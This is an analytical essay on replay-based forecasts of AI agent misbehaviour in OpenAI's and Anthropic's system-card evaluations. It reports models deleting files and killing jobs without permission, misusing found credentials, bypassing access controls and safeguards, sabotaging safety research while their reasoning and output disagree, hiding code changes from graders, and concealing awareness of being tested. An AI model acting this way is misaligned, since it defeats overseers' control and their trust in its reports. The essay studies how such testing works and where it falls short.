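A tool simulator can answer any call. Williams and colleagues trace theirs to *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024) by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, in which a language model takes the place of the agent's tools. *SafeAgent* (2025) sets out the basic design. At step t, the simulator receives the user's instruction u, the session so far τ and the agent's latest action a, and writes the result

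w_t = S(u, τ_{t−1}, a_t).

*SafeAgent* also has an adversarial version of its simulator, which receives a description of the task's risks and instructions to make the results dangerous. If the agent opens a manuscript, for example, the simulator has to put confidential data or a biased statement in it. This finds failures quickly, but it can't forecast how common they will be, because the number of dangerous situations depends on the simulator's instructions rather than on users' sessions.

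Even a neutral simulator has to keep its invented results consistent with each other. If the candidate files a ticket at call 25 and lists all tickets at call 40, the list has to include the new ticket. A consistent, well-formed result can still be false, because the simulator has no evidence of what the build server would have returned unless someone supplies it.

### What OpenAI gave its simulator

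OpenAI's simulator draws on all the other methods. The company tested it on roughly 120,000 of its own employees' Codex sessions, sampled uniformly from those for which it had the full state of the code. Williams and colleagues chose internal traffic partly because they consider it essential to assess a model's risks before the company uses it internally, and partly because coding agents are especially hard to replay.

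The candidate regenerates the last assistant turn of each session. In Codex, a turn runs from a user's message to the agent's final answer and can contain many tool calls, so the candidate works through a whole request. The prefix omits what the source model did in that last turn but keeps any mess that model left in earlier turns.

OpenAI gave the simulator four aids. One is the original trajectory, which OpenAI says includes the turn the candidate is about to replace. When the candidate repeats a call the source model made, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt that result. This also preserves failures, so in the build-fixing example the package server would time out again. The trajectory becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from the source model's.

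The recorded turn could also bias the simulation. It contains the results of the source model's choices, and a simulator that relies too heavily on them may steer the candidate towards the same outcome. If the source model's repair failed, the simulator might return a similar failure even if the candidate's repair was better.

Access to the codebase reduces that risk. OpenAI checks out the version of the code that the original session used, including untracked files, and places it in a container. The simulator can run the candidate's commands there and return the output, as long as they need no network or other outside service. If the candidate edits a file and reruns the tests, the results reflect that edit. Williams and colleagues suggest that the same approach would work for non-coding tasks that depend on external files.

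The simulator can also search a database of tool calls and results from other conversations. With these examples, a simulated build server log will have the right fields, length and error codes, but the examples can't supply the contents of the particular log that the candidate tried to fetch.

For those contents, the simulator has read-only access to network services. It can look up the entry in the issue tracker and use it to write a realistic reply. But it retrieves the entry as it is today, which may include a comment from the colleague who repaired the test. If the simulator passes that on, the candidate gets information that didn't exist during the original session. Read-only access also can't show what a change would have done. When the candidate deletes a virtual machine, the simulator can check that the machine exists, but it has to make up the confirmation and then treat the machine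 as gone for the rest of the session.

### Can a judge pick out the real session?

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a discriminator, a language model built on GPT-5.4, a shared prefix followed by two versions of the final turn, and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 wrote the original with real tools, and GPT-5.5 wrote the other with simulated tools. Without the four aids, the discriminator picked the simulated turn in only 11.6% of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that the team tested appeared to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

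A simple model makes these percentages easier to read. Suppose the discriminator finds a clear giveaway in a share q of the pairs and guesses in the rest. The simulated turn then wins a share w = (1 − q)/2, so q = 1 − 2w. Applied to all of OpenAI's published Codex tests, this gives:

| Candidate | Simulator's aids | Discriminator | Simulated turn wins | Implied share with a giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
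| GPT-5.5 | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | Trajectory and codebase | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rebuilt workspace; others not listed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 15% |

The second row comes from the GPT-5.5 system card, where OpenAI reports the inverse figure, that the original won 52.5% of the time. The last row comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement over a simulator without aids is too large to dismiss. The test is also stricter than necessary in one respect. The two turns come from different models, so a discriminator might recognise GPT-5.5's writing style even if every tool result were perfect.

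The near-parity of 49.5% is less reliable. OpenAI used agents to tune the prompts over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and strengthening the discriminator, since any simulator can fool a weak one. The final score comes from the discriminator that the simulator had been tuned to beat, and Williams and colleagues don't report a score from a fresh one. In the two later tests, which used a newer model as the discriminator, the simulated turn won about 42% of the time. A likely reason for the drop is that the newer discriminator noticed more, but this isn't certain because the sessions and the candidates had also changed.

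GPT-5.4 was also the source model, the simulator and the discriminator in the original test. If it is wrong about how a service behaves, it can produce a false result as the simulator and then accept that result when acting as the discriminator. People who work with the service every day would be better at catching such errors.

An average near 50% can also hide large errors that cancel out. If the simulated turn won 90% of comparisons involving local files and 9% of those involving the network, an equal mix would average 49.5%. A breakdown by type of tool would show whether this had happened. Without one, a tester can't assume that the simulator is as good at imitating a cloud service, where it may be guessing, as it is at running tests, where it has a real codebase.

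A harder problem is that the discriminator judges whether a tool result looks real, while the forecast depends partly on whether it is true. Suppose the candidate pushes its changes to the build server and checks whether the build passes. The real build would have failed because a password was missing from the server's settings, but the simulator reports success. The candidate tells the programmer that the build passes, and the grader marks this as honest because the tool result supports it. In live use, the candidate would have had to deal with the failure, and might have searched for the password or hidden the problem. The replay misses this situation, in which the candidate might misbehave, even though nothing in the simulated turn looks wrong.

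A tester could check accuracy directly by hiding the recorded result of a call, having the simulator generate one and comparing the two. For local commands, the container would also provide true results for new calls. OpenAI says that the aids are essential to realism and therefore to the quality of the estimates, but the published comparisons of the aids measure only realism. It would be more useful to run same-model replay with and without each aid and measure how far the misbehaviour rates moved towards the real ones.

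A simulator that fools the discriminator may still not fool the candidate, because the discriminator only reads a finished turn, while the candidate can test the environment by making another call. The Astra system card describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra invented cybersecurity tasks and used other language models to simulate every tool. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. OpenAI's simulator may well make fewer mistakes, because it has an original session to work from and AISI's tasks had none.

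Finally, the replay forecasts misbehaviour only for work that OpenAI could rebuild. The sample leaves out every session for which OpenAI lacked the full code state, and for the Astra replay OpenAI also required a recoverable conversation and workspace and at least one tool call. These conditions are reasonable because the simulator needs the files, but they probably exclude many sessions that took place largely on remote machines or in cloud services, where an agent can do serious damage.

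### How the replayed rates compare with real ones

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own internal sessions, with the simulator answering its tool calls. The rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real internal use, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words. This is encouraging because the setting is much harder, and errors in the simulated environment had caused the worst forecasts in the ChatGPT study.

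But same-model replay tests the simulator under favourable conditions. The original trajectory helps most when the new continuation resembles the old one, and Gonuguntla's experiments suggest that a model stays much closer to its own recorded session than a different model does. The simulator has to invent more for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, and the same-model result doesn't measure how well it does that.

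Error bars can also be wide for rare behaviour. If a serious kind of misbehaviour appears in 0.01% of turns, 120,000 sessions would yield about 12 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about half and 1.7 times the observed rate. Agreement within the error bars is therefore much stronger evidence when the misbehaviour is common and minor.

### The GPT-5.5 forecast

The GPT-5.5 system card reports a slightly different version of the experiment. OpenAI took prefixes from internal sessions, some by GPT-5.4 and some by a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, and had both GPT-5.4 and the finished GPT-5.5 continue each one. A grader then assigned the final turn a category of misalignment and a severity from 0 to 4.

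Mixing the prefixes partly addresses the problem that a new model creates different situations from an old one. If a share λ of the prefixes comes from the old model Y and the rest from the pre-final version X′, the replay measures

λ · r(X→Y) + (1 − λ) · r(X→X′).

The second part should be close to what the finished model X will encounter in its own sessions. But a developer can collect those prefixes only after letting its staff use an early version of the model. The forecast can therefore inform decisions about wider internal use or public release, but not the decision to let the first employees use the model.

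OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was low severity. The rate at severity 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached severity 4. OpenAI then grouped the flagged cases by the user's situation and the agent's harmful action, with human review, until the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, to ignore the user's limits on what it could change, and to act when the user had only asked a question.

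The first of these increases needs careful interpretation because the transcript presents the earlier assistant turns as the candidate's own, although another model wrote them. The replay may therefore contribute to any confusion the agent has about which changes in the project are its own. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the cases involved work from earlier assistant turns and how many involved the user's own work.

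The grader was good at detecting serious misbehaviour that its instructions described. OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real internal transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, and it gave them that rating 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI also removed individual categories from the instructions to see how the grader would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. The grader still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least severity 2, but it rated fewer than half of them severity 3.

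That drop matters because OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts at severity 3 and 4. A new kind of serious misbehaviour would probably be flagged, but it could easily be rated low-severity, and few people read those cases. OpenAI says it is developing more checks to send unusual cases to review. Until those checks work, the finding of no new severe misalignment in the replay is weaker than readers might assume from the grader's 97.6%.

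### Whether later traffic confirmed the forecasts

OpenAI has published much less checking of its Codex forecasts than of its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.4. Neither the June paper nor the GPT-5.6 Sol card compares the GPT-5.5 Codex forecast with GPT-5.5's later internal traffic. OpenAI says it could not fairly validate the ChatGPT forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card because it had since changed its simulation. It promised to prioritize validation for future system cards.

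The GPT-5.6 Sol card contains the closest thing to a confirmed forecast of agent behavior. OpenAI used the same mixed-prefix design, with all four aids, to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. It defines these as misaligned actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI monitored real internal use of the new model, it saw "increases of similar magnitude".

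This is evidence that a replay with simulated tools can predict the direction of a change in agent behaviour. But the card's text gives no figures for the live increase, so outsiders can't calculate the forecast's error. It also doesn't state whether OpenAI finalized the forecast before seeing the live results, as it did for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. Some of the prefixes came from a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI already had some live experience with a very similar model.

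The absolute rate was still low. The longest bar in OpenAI's chart was 0.00251, or about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, an employee who gives an agent twenty tasks a day would see roughly one serious incident a month. OpenAI suspects that part of the cause is the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Customers who use other settings may see a different rate, and OpenAI warns in all three system cards that the internal results don't directly measure the safety of external use.

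### The replay of GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI instead forecast a decrease in flagged behavior. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same 54,218 internal tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra. Searching for credentials, however, became more common.

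Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in serious cases. If both models were equally likely to receive each of the 107 flags, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur less than once in a thousand times. OpenAI reports a 53% reduction, but with so few cases, a true reduction anywhere between about 30% and 70% would fit the data.

The rates are harder to compare across system cards. GPT-5.6 Sol's longest bar in the June chart was about 0.25%, but its total in the September replay was 0.135%. The tasks were different, OpenAI had expanded its list of misalignment categories from 6 to 11, and it describes the severity levels only as similar. Comparing two models directly on the same tasks avoids most of these problems, as it did in the ChatGPT study.

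Simulator errors can distort the comparison even though both models had the same simulator. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages. If the simulator wrote that token into the settings, it also created the opportunity to misuse it. An agent that looks in more places gives the simulator more chances to invent a credential. The rise in credential searching may be real, but the number of credentials found may depend on the simulation.

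Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The replay may have looked artificial, or Astra may bring up the possibility of a test more often in every setting. The original sessions came from several models, so they don't provide Astra's normal rate. OpenAI considers the discriminator's 42.6% more informative for this reason, but that test measures what GPT-5.6 Sol could detect as a reader. Astra's rate in its own live internal sessions would provide the missing comparison.

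OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which it found no sign of such awareness in either model's reasoning. Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it had recognised a test, but it can't rule out awareness that never appeared in the reasoning. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that Astra recognises tests at least as often as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses its greater control over its written reasoning to avoid saying so.

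The same concern applies to the flags. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, but it also reports in the card that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less reliably than those of earlier models. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore come from the grader missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions can be recognised without the reasoning, so the grader is more likely to miss subtle deception than a deleted database.

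Even taken at face value, the replay shows a smaller improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than OpenAI's purpose-built tests do. In one such test, the agent faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a separate system. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra made none. According to the LessWrong post, the largest improvements came in tests related to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the replay of ordinary internal work, Astra's rate of serious flags was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's remaining cases included bypassing access controls and changing a safeguard on production deployments.

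## Cutting the transcript just before or just after misbehaviour: two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary tasks with GPT-6 Astra and got only 34 flags for serious misbehaviour. A tester who starts from sessions in which an agent has already misbehaved will see many more failures for the same effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two tests that do this. In the destructiveness test, Anthropic cut real coding sessions just before an agent did something destructive, to see whether the new model would do the same. In the continuation test, outside testers gave the model transcripts that already contained small acts of sabotage against AI safety research, to see whether it would continue the sabotage.

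Anthropic published the card in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the company's most capable model at the time, and Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners because of the model's hacking skills. Both tests compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model.

### Destructive commands in Claude Code

Anthropic's main new concern about Mythos Preview was that it might take reckless steps to finish a user's task. The company found internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a model had acted destructively without explicit permission. These actions included forcing a change through Git (which stores a project's versions), deleting files and killing running jobs.

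Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive act. It then had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each generate one action from that point, and a language model judged whether each action was clearly destructive, borderline or neither.

When the transcript is cut this late, one action can reveal a lot. The judge can also tell from a command's text that it is meant to delete a folder, whether or not the folder still exists, so stale state matters much less than in a long replay. But a model that runs a harmless check first and acts destructively on the next call would pass.

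A model could also pass the Claude Code test by doing nothing useful, because that test doesn't measure ineffectiveness. Anthropic measured it in a separate test with invented tasks and simulated tools, where the model had to finish a half-completed job under time pressure with no human to ask. Graders counted runs as destructive if the model took destructive actions, and as ineffective if it gave up without properly looking for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%.

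Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6 on prefixes from both models' sessions, but Anthropic says the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions were used. Anthropic shows the rates only as bars in a chart. *Claude Code*, a page in an unofficial online summary of the card, gives two sets of estimates from the chart. The page's text gives rates of about 40% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for Mythos Preview on Opus 4.6's prefixes. Its caption gives 40–48% and 18–25% but doesn't specify which prefixes they cover. By these estimates, Opus 4.6 was about 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to act destructively. Anthropic confirms only that the rates were below 50%.

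### Why a model looks worse on its own failures

Anthropic used both models' sessions because it thought an off-policy prefix might affect the result. Using both sets also exposes a selection effect. Suppose models A and B are equally reckless but in different situations. A tends to delete files when the disk is full, and B tends to force changes through Git when a merge fails. Each acts destructively 40% of the time in its own weak spots and 5% of the time in the other's. A tester who collects failures from each model's sessions and resamples both models would get these rates:

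| Source of the prefixes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A's failures | 40% | 5% |
| B's failures | 5% | 40% |

If the prefixes come only from A's failures, A looks eight times worse than B, and the reverse is true if they come only from B's. An equal mix gives both models 22.5%, which correctly shows that they are equally reckless if the two weak spots are equally common.

Two models that tie on an equal mix of prefixes may still differ in real use. Suppose A's weak spots come up in 2% of sessions and B's in 0.2%, and each model acts destructively 40% of the time at its own weak spots, 5% of the time at the other's, and never elsewhere. A then acts destructively in 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.81% of its sessions and B in 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.002 × 0.40 = 0.18%, so A does so four and a half times as often. Crossing the prefixes puts both models at the same disadvantage, but it doesn't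 restore the frequencies that the tester discarded by keeping only failures.

This makes the direction of Anthropic's result more convincing than its size. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally destructive but in different situations, each should have looked worse on its own prefixes. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, including the set from its own line of models, so selection alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

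The two sets were not perfectly matched, however. Anthropic took the Mythos Preview prefixes from multiple versions of the model, so the final version was tested partly on failures of earlier versions. Anthropic says those earlier versions behaved somewhat worse in this respect. Later training may have fixed some of the weaknesses behind those failures, while Opus 4.6 still had all of its own. A set built only from failures of the final Mythos Preview would have been a harder and fairer test.

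Crossing the prefixes also can't separate the selection effect from the effect of continuing another model's work. Every prefix from Opus 4.6 is off-policy for Mythos Preview and was also chosen because Opus 4.6 failed there. If Mythos Preview does better, either fact could be the reason. A tester could separate the two effects by choosing branch points by situation instead of outcome. For example, the sample could include every point where a failed merge blocked the agent, whether the agent then forced the change or asked the user.

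### A third model has an unfair advantage

Now add model C, which is also destructive 40% of the time in its own weak spots and 5% of the time in A's and B's. On the mixed prefixes, A and B act destructively 22.5% of the time and C only 5%. C looks more than four times as safe as A and B only because the tester collected no failures from its sessions.

Anthropic discusses this bias in connection with its automated behavioural audit, a separate test in which one model investigates another. The investigator plays the user, invents or operates the tools, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. Anthropic ran about 2,300 investigations per model from about 1,150 scenario descriptions. In some scenarios, the investigator's task was to explore continuations of real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly.

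Anthropic acknowledges that a new model that behaves just as badly, but in different scenarios, would look better than it is. It expects any such bias mainly to favour Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly, since none of the sessions came from that model. It also says that the audit's results did not vary much with which model supplied the sessions, and that it is looking for ways to improve coverage without this kind of resampling.

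That reassurance is hard to apply to the Claude Code test, where the source of the prefixes made a large difference. The two findings are compatible because only some of the audit's scenarios came from real sessions, and an investigator could take each scenario in a new direction. In the Claude Code test, every prefix led directly to a known failure, and the model could take only one action. When a test stays close to a recorded failure, its result depends more on which model produced that failure.

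Before release, a candidate model is usually in model C's position. It has no sessions of its own, so all the failures come from older models. A developer who relies on those failures will tend to see progress even if the candidate has merely developed different weaknesses. Anthropic could cross the prefixes only because its staff had been using early versions of Mythos Preview since February 24, about six weeks before it published the card.

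To decide whether to allow that internal use, Anthropic had spent 24 hours running about a dozen checks on the model. In one, it replayed a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents and monitored the results. Taking all prompts from a period avoids the bias towards known failures, but makes rare failures hard to find. The checks missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only once Anthropic's staff were using the model. Anthropic blames limitations including the rarity of the worst behaviours, the difficulty of faking very long sessions and the small number of people with access. The replay was only one of the checks, so these misses don't show how well it would have worked on a larger scale.

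### Why the models often didn't repeat the act

Each prefix in the Claude Code test leads up to a destructive action that a model took, yet the resampled rates were below 50%. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can delete a file in one run and ask for permission in the next. A recorded failure therefore doesn't show that the failure was likely.

As before, D(h) is the share of ordinary branch points that are h, and p(h) is the chance that the model acts destructively at h. The model's overall rate of destructive action in ordinary use is therefore r = Σ_h D(h) · p(h).

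A point enters the set of failures only if the recorded action was destructive, so its share of that set is D(h) · p(h) / r. When the same model continues from those points, it acts destructively at the rate

s = Σ_h D(h) · p(h)² / r = r + Var(p) / r,

where Var(p) is the variance of p across ordinary branch points. The resampled rate therefore depends on how unevenly the risk is spread as well as on how much risk there is. Three invented models show the effect:

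| Where the model acts destructively | Rate in ordinary use | Rate when resampled from its own failures |
|---|---|---|
| At 1% of points, 40% of the time | 0.4% | 40% |
| At 0.1% of points, 40% of the time | 0.04% | 40% |
| At every point, 0.4% of the time | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The top two models have the same resampled rate, although one is ten times as destructive in use. The top model is also exactly as destructive in use as the bottom one, but their resampled rates differ by a factor of a hundred. We therefore can't tell from a rate of 40% in the Claude Code test how often a user will lose files.

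In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview was less reckless than earlier models, but the company saw a higher rate of reckless incidents in actual use. Anthropic attributes the higher rate to the model's widening range of uses and, to a lesser extent, to worse behaviour in early versions. A model can be safer at each risky point and still cause more incidents if people give it work with more of those points.

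Monitoring ordinary traffic gives a better idea of how often a model misbehaves. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos Preview, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The monitoring covered a different set of behaviours from the Claude Code test, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the result shows how rare serious misbehaviour can be in a sample not selected for failures.

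Anthropic takes the rates below 50% as a sign that destructive behaviour is abnormal even in these situations. That is reasonable for the average, but an average of 40% could also mean that the model always deletes the files at 40% of the points and almost never at the rest. The recorded failures would then be a mixture of reliable faults and unlucky accidents. A developer would want to distinguish the two, because a user who runs into a reliable fault will probably get the same result on every attempt. Anthropic drew only one action per model from each prefix, so its results don't distinguish these cases.

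Labelling errors can also lower the rate. If Anthropic mistook an authorised deletion for a destructive act when it selected the sessions, the judge might correctly find nothing wrong with the same deletion in the replay. Human annotators could not confirm the intended misbehaviour at some of Min and colleagues' branch points, and Anthropic doesn't report a similar check.

### Transcripts that already contain sabotage

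The continuation test starts after the misbehaviour has begun. It concerns a danger that rarely shows up in ordinary coding sessions. If an AI company uses its own models to help with AI safety research, a model could quietly do that work badly. For example, it might weaken a set of training examples or leave an unwelcome result out of a summary.

Outside testers first gave Mythos Preview research tasks that it had opportunities to sabotage, without prompting it to do so. They found no sabotage, and the model almost never refused to help. A result of zero leaves little to compare between models and doesn't show what a model would do if sabotage had already begun. The testers therefore had the models continue trajectories in which the assistant had already taken small steps to compromise the research.

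In an invented case, an agent is preparing data to train another model to accept being switched off. In the transcript, it has already rewritten a few examples to teach this less clearly and has told nobody. The candidate now has to prepare the next batch. It can weaken those examples too, prepare them properly without mentioning the earlier ones, or report the damage and repair it. The testers wanted to study this kind of choice.

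The testers ran two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions saved at different stages of the model's development, and compared them with Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the share of runs in which each model actively continued the sabotage and, among those runs, the share in which its output did not match its private reasoning:

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Output and reasoning disagreed, among those runs |
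|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 12% | 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 7% | No separate figure |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |

Anthropic gives a single figure of 65% for Mythos Preview. It belongs in the first row because, unless the card says otherwise, the testers' results come from an early version of the model.

According to the card's summary, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as prior models to continue. This is true of both checkpoints compared with Opus 4.6, and the earlier checkpoint continued four times as often as Opus 4.6. Going by the rounded figures, however, the later checkpoint continued less than twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. The rate fell from 12% at the earlier checkpoint to 7% at the later one, which suggests that later training helped. Both checkpoints were unreleased, so the rate for the version that Anthropic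 gave its partners is unknown.

### Continuing in secret

The mismatch between reasoning and output is the more worrying result. In the invented example, the model might reason that vague examples will make the training less effective, then tell the user only that the batch is ready. The testers interpret this kind of mismatch as a sign of covert behaviour. If the 65% applies to the same runs as the 12%, the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint continued the sabotage and misrepresented what it was doing in nearly 8 of every 100 runs. For Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives between one and two in every 1,000.

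Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs, which matters because so few of Opus 4.6's runs continued the sabotage. But the percentages imply a minimum: a share that rounds to 5% requires at least 19 cases, since one in 18 would round to 6%, and a share that rounds to 65% requires at least 17. Even with counts that small (1 discrepancy in 19 cases for Opus 4.6 and 11 in 17 for Mythos Preview), chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The gap is therefore probably real, though the evidence would be weaker if most of the cases came from a few similar scenarios.

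The measure works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. A model would show no discrepancy if it told the user about the sabotage, or if it mentioned the sabotage neither to the user nor in its reasoning. Opus 4.6's 5% could therefore reflect greater openness or less revealing reasoning. Anthropic says a training incident inadvertently gave Mythos Preview and other recent models some incentive affecting what they write in their reasoning, so the testers can't assume the reasoning is complete.

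Anthropic judges that, overall, Mythos Preview's reasoning predicts its behaviour better than earlier models' reasoning predicted theirs. This can be true of ordinary behaviour even if the model is unusually misleading in the small share of runs where it continues sabotage, which are the runs where a developer would most need the reasoning and the output to agree. In its 24-hour review, Anthropic also found that an early version was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor.

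### What changes when the misbehaviour is written for the test

The prefixes in the continuation test came from a system that generates transcripts, not from logs of real use. The testers therefore did not need to wait for a model to sabotage research, which none had done in the unprompted tests, or build the set from the failures of one of the models they were comparing. This makes the selection effect that complicates the Claude Code test less of a concern here. It could return in a weaker form if one of the compared models wrote the transcripts, since that model might more readily continue its own style or reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say which model wrote them.

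The disadvantage is that the rates don't reflect how often such situations arise. The testers chose how serious the earlier acts were, how clearly the transcript revealed them and how many there were. More blatant sabotage might have lowered the rate, because the models would have noticed the problem more easily, or raised it, because the pattern would have been stronger. The 12% rate is useful mainly for comparison with the other models' rates on the same prefixes.

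The testers make a related point. A model would normally reach such a context only after starting to compromise research itself, so they don't regard the test as a direct measure of behaviour in deployment. In symbols, the chance that a model both starts and continues sabotage is

P(starts) × P(continues | has started).

The unprompted tests bear on the first factor, and the result was zero. The continuation test measures how often a model continues after someone else has written the start in its name, which differs from the second factor. A model that began the sabotage on its own would presumably have some tendency to do so, which could also make it much more likely to continue. The 12% could therefore be far too low for the case that matters most, or irrelevant if no version of Mythos Preview would ever start. The testers warn against relying too heavily on the zero, because the models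 may have recognised the unprompted tests as tests without saying so.

A model could also end up with a compromised history outside the test. A user might switch to Mythos Preview halfway through a session that another model had sabotaged, or an attacker who controlled the stored messages could insert misbehaviour. It would then matter whether the model reports and repairs the damage, and the testers give this as a reason the test is valuable despite its artificial starting point.

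The published rates answer only part of that question because they count only the runs in which a model actively continued the sabotage. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint did not do so in 88% of its runs. In some of those, it may have told the user about the earlier acts. In others, it may have done the remaining work properly but left the damaged part in place, so the research would still be compromised. A model may also disown the earlier turns as text it did not write. Separate counts for these outcomes would show whether Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at exposing sabotage as well as at refusing to join in.

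### Who ran the test, and how Anthropic responded

The card doesn't name the outside testers. Their approach closely resembles that of the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which AISI had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI tested four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no sabotage. Mythos Preview wasn't among them, so the resemblance doesn't establish who tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, does name AISI in a section on outside alignment testing.

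The AISI study also shows why people need to check the grading in such tests. An automatic grader flagged some of the models' work as sabotage, but when AISI's researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged cases, every one was a false alarm. Clumsy work and deliberate sabotage can look alike in a transcript. The continuation test could make false alarms more common, because a grader that has just read about sabotage may be more likely to flag what follows. Anthropic gives no error rate for the grading of Mythos Preview, though a grader that was equally prone to false alarms with every model would leave their ranking largely unchanged.

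Anthropic said it was disappointed by how much more easily this kind of *prefill* could manipulate the tested version of Mythos Preview. A prefill is text that someone other than the model places in the model's own turns. The company believes the weakness is fairly narrow, noting that the model had improved on prefills meant to elicit ordinary misuse, such as help with weapons, and was less inclined to compromise research of its own accord.

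Other Anthropic results suggest that the weakness may be a little broader. When the company tested how well Mythos Preview followed the document that sets out its intended values, the lowest-scoring conversations included some in which the model continued a harmful prefill instead of refusing. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, even though it did better on most alignment measures. Neither finding concerns research sabotage, but they suggest that a model's own behaviour can improve without the model becoming equally good at rejecting bad behaviour in its history.

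Outside readers have been more worried about the result than Anthropic. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* calls it the most worrisome part of the card's alignment section, particularly because the model's reasoning became less faithful when it continued the sabotage. Anthropic is right that the test requires a situation its model had not been seen to create, but the critics are also right that if that situation ever arose, a model that hides its part in sabotage would be harder to catch.

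### A newer test based on real misbehaviour

Reckless behaviour remained a problem in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it recognised them as transgressions at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported that Mythos 5.1 had sometimes worked around safety checks during internal use, again in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Neither that card nor the one for Opus 4.8 has a separate section on resampling Claude Code sessions.

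The closest recent figure comes from a different test, described in Anthropic's October 2026 model report (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it had seen Claude hide code changes from the automatic grader during some training exercises. It then gave newer models the records of those sessions and asked them to summarise the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes in 96.2% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well, and the other Claude models in the comparison did worse.

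Like the continuation test, this one places the branch point after the misbehaviour. But the misbehaviour was real, so the testers did not have to guess what a Claude model's deception would look like. The test also measures disclosure, which the published results for Mythos Preview do not include. Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the hidden changes in 96.2% of its summaries and left them out of about one in 26.

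The request for a summary probably makes disclosure easier, because it directs the model's attention to the whole session and gives it an obvious place to mention the changes. If the user asked for the next feature instead, a model might build on the altered code without mentioning the changes. Anthropic could test this by keeping the same prefixes and replacing the summary request with an ordinary follow-up task.

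## Re-running a real incident with newer models: Anthropic's 2026 security-test breaches

Anthropic has also replayed misbehaviour that affected real organisations. In July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and in August it found a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, examines why this happened and whether newer models would do the same.

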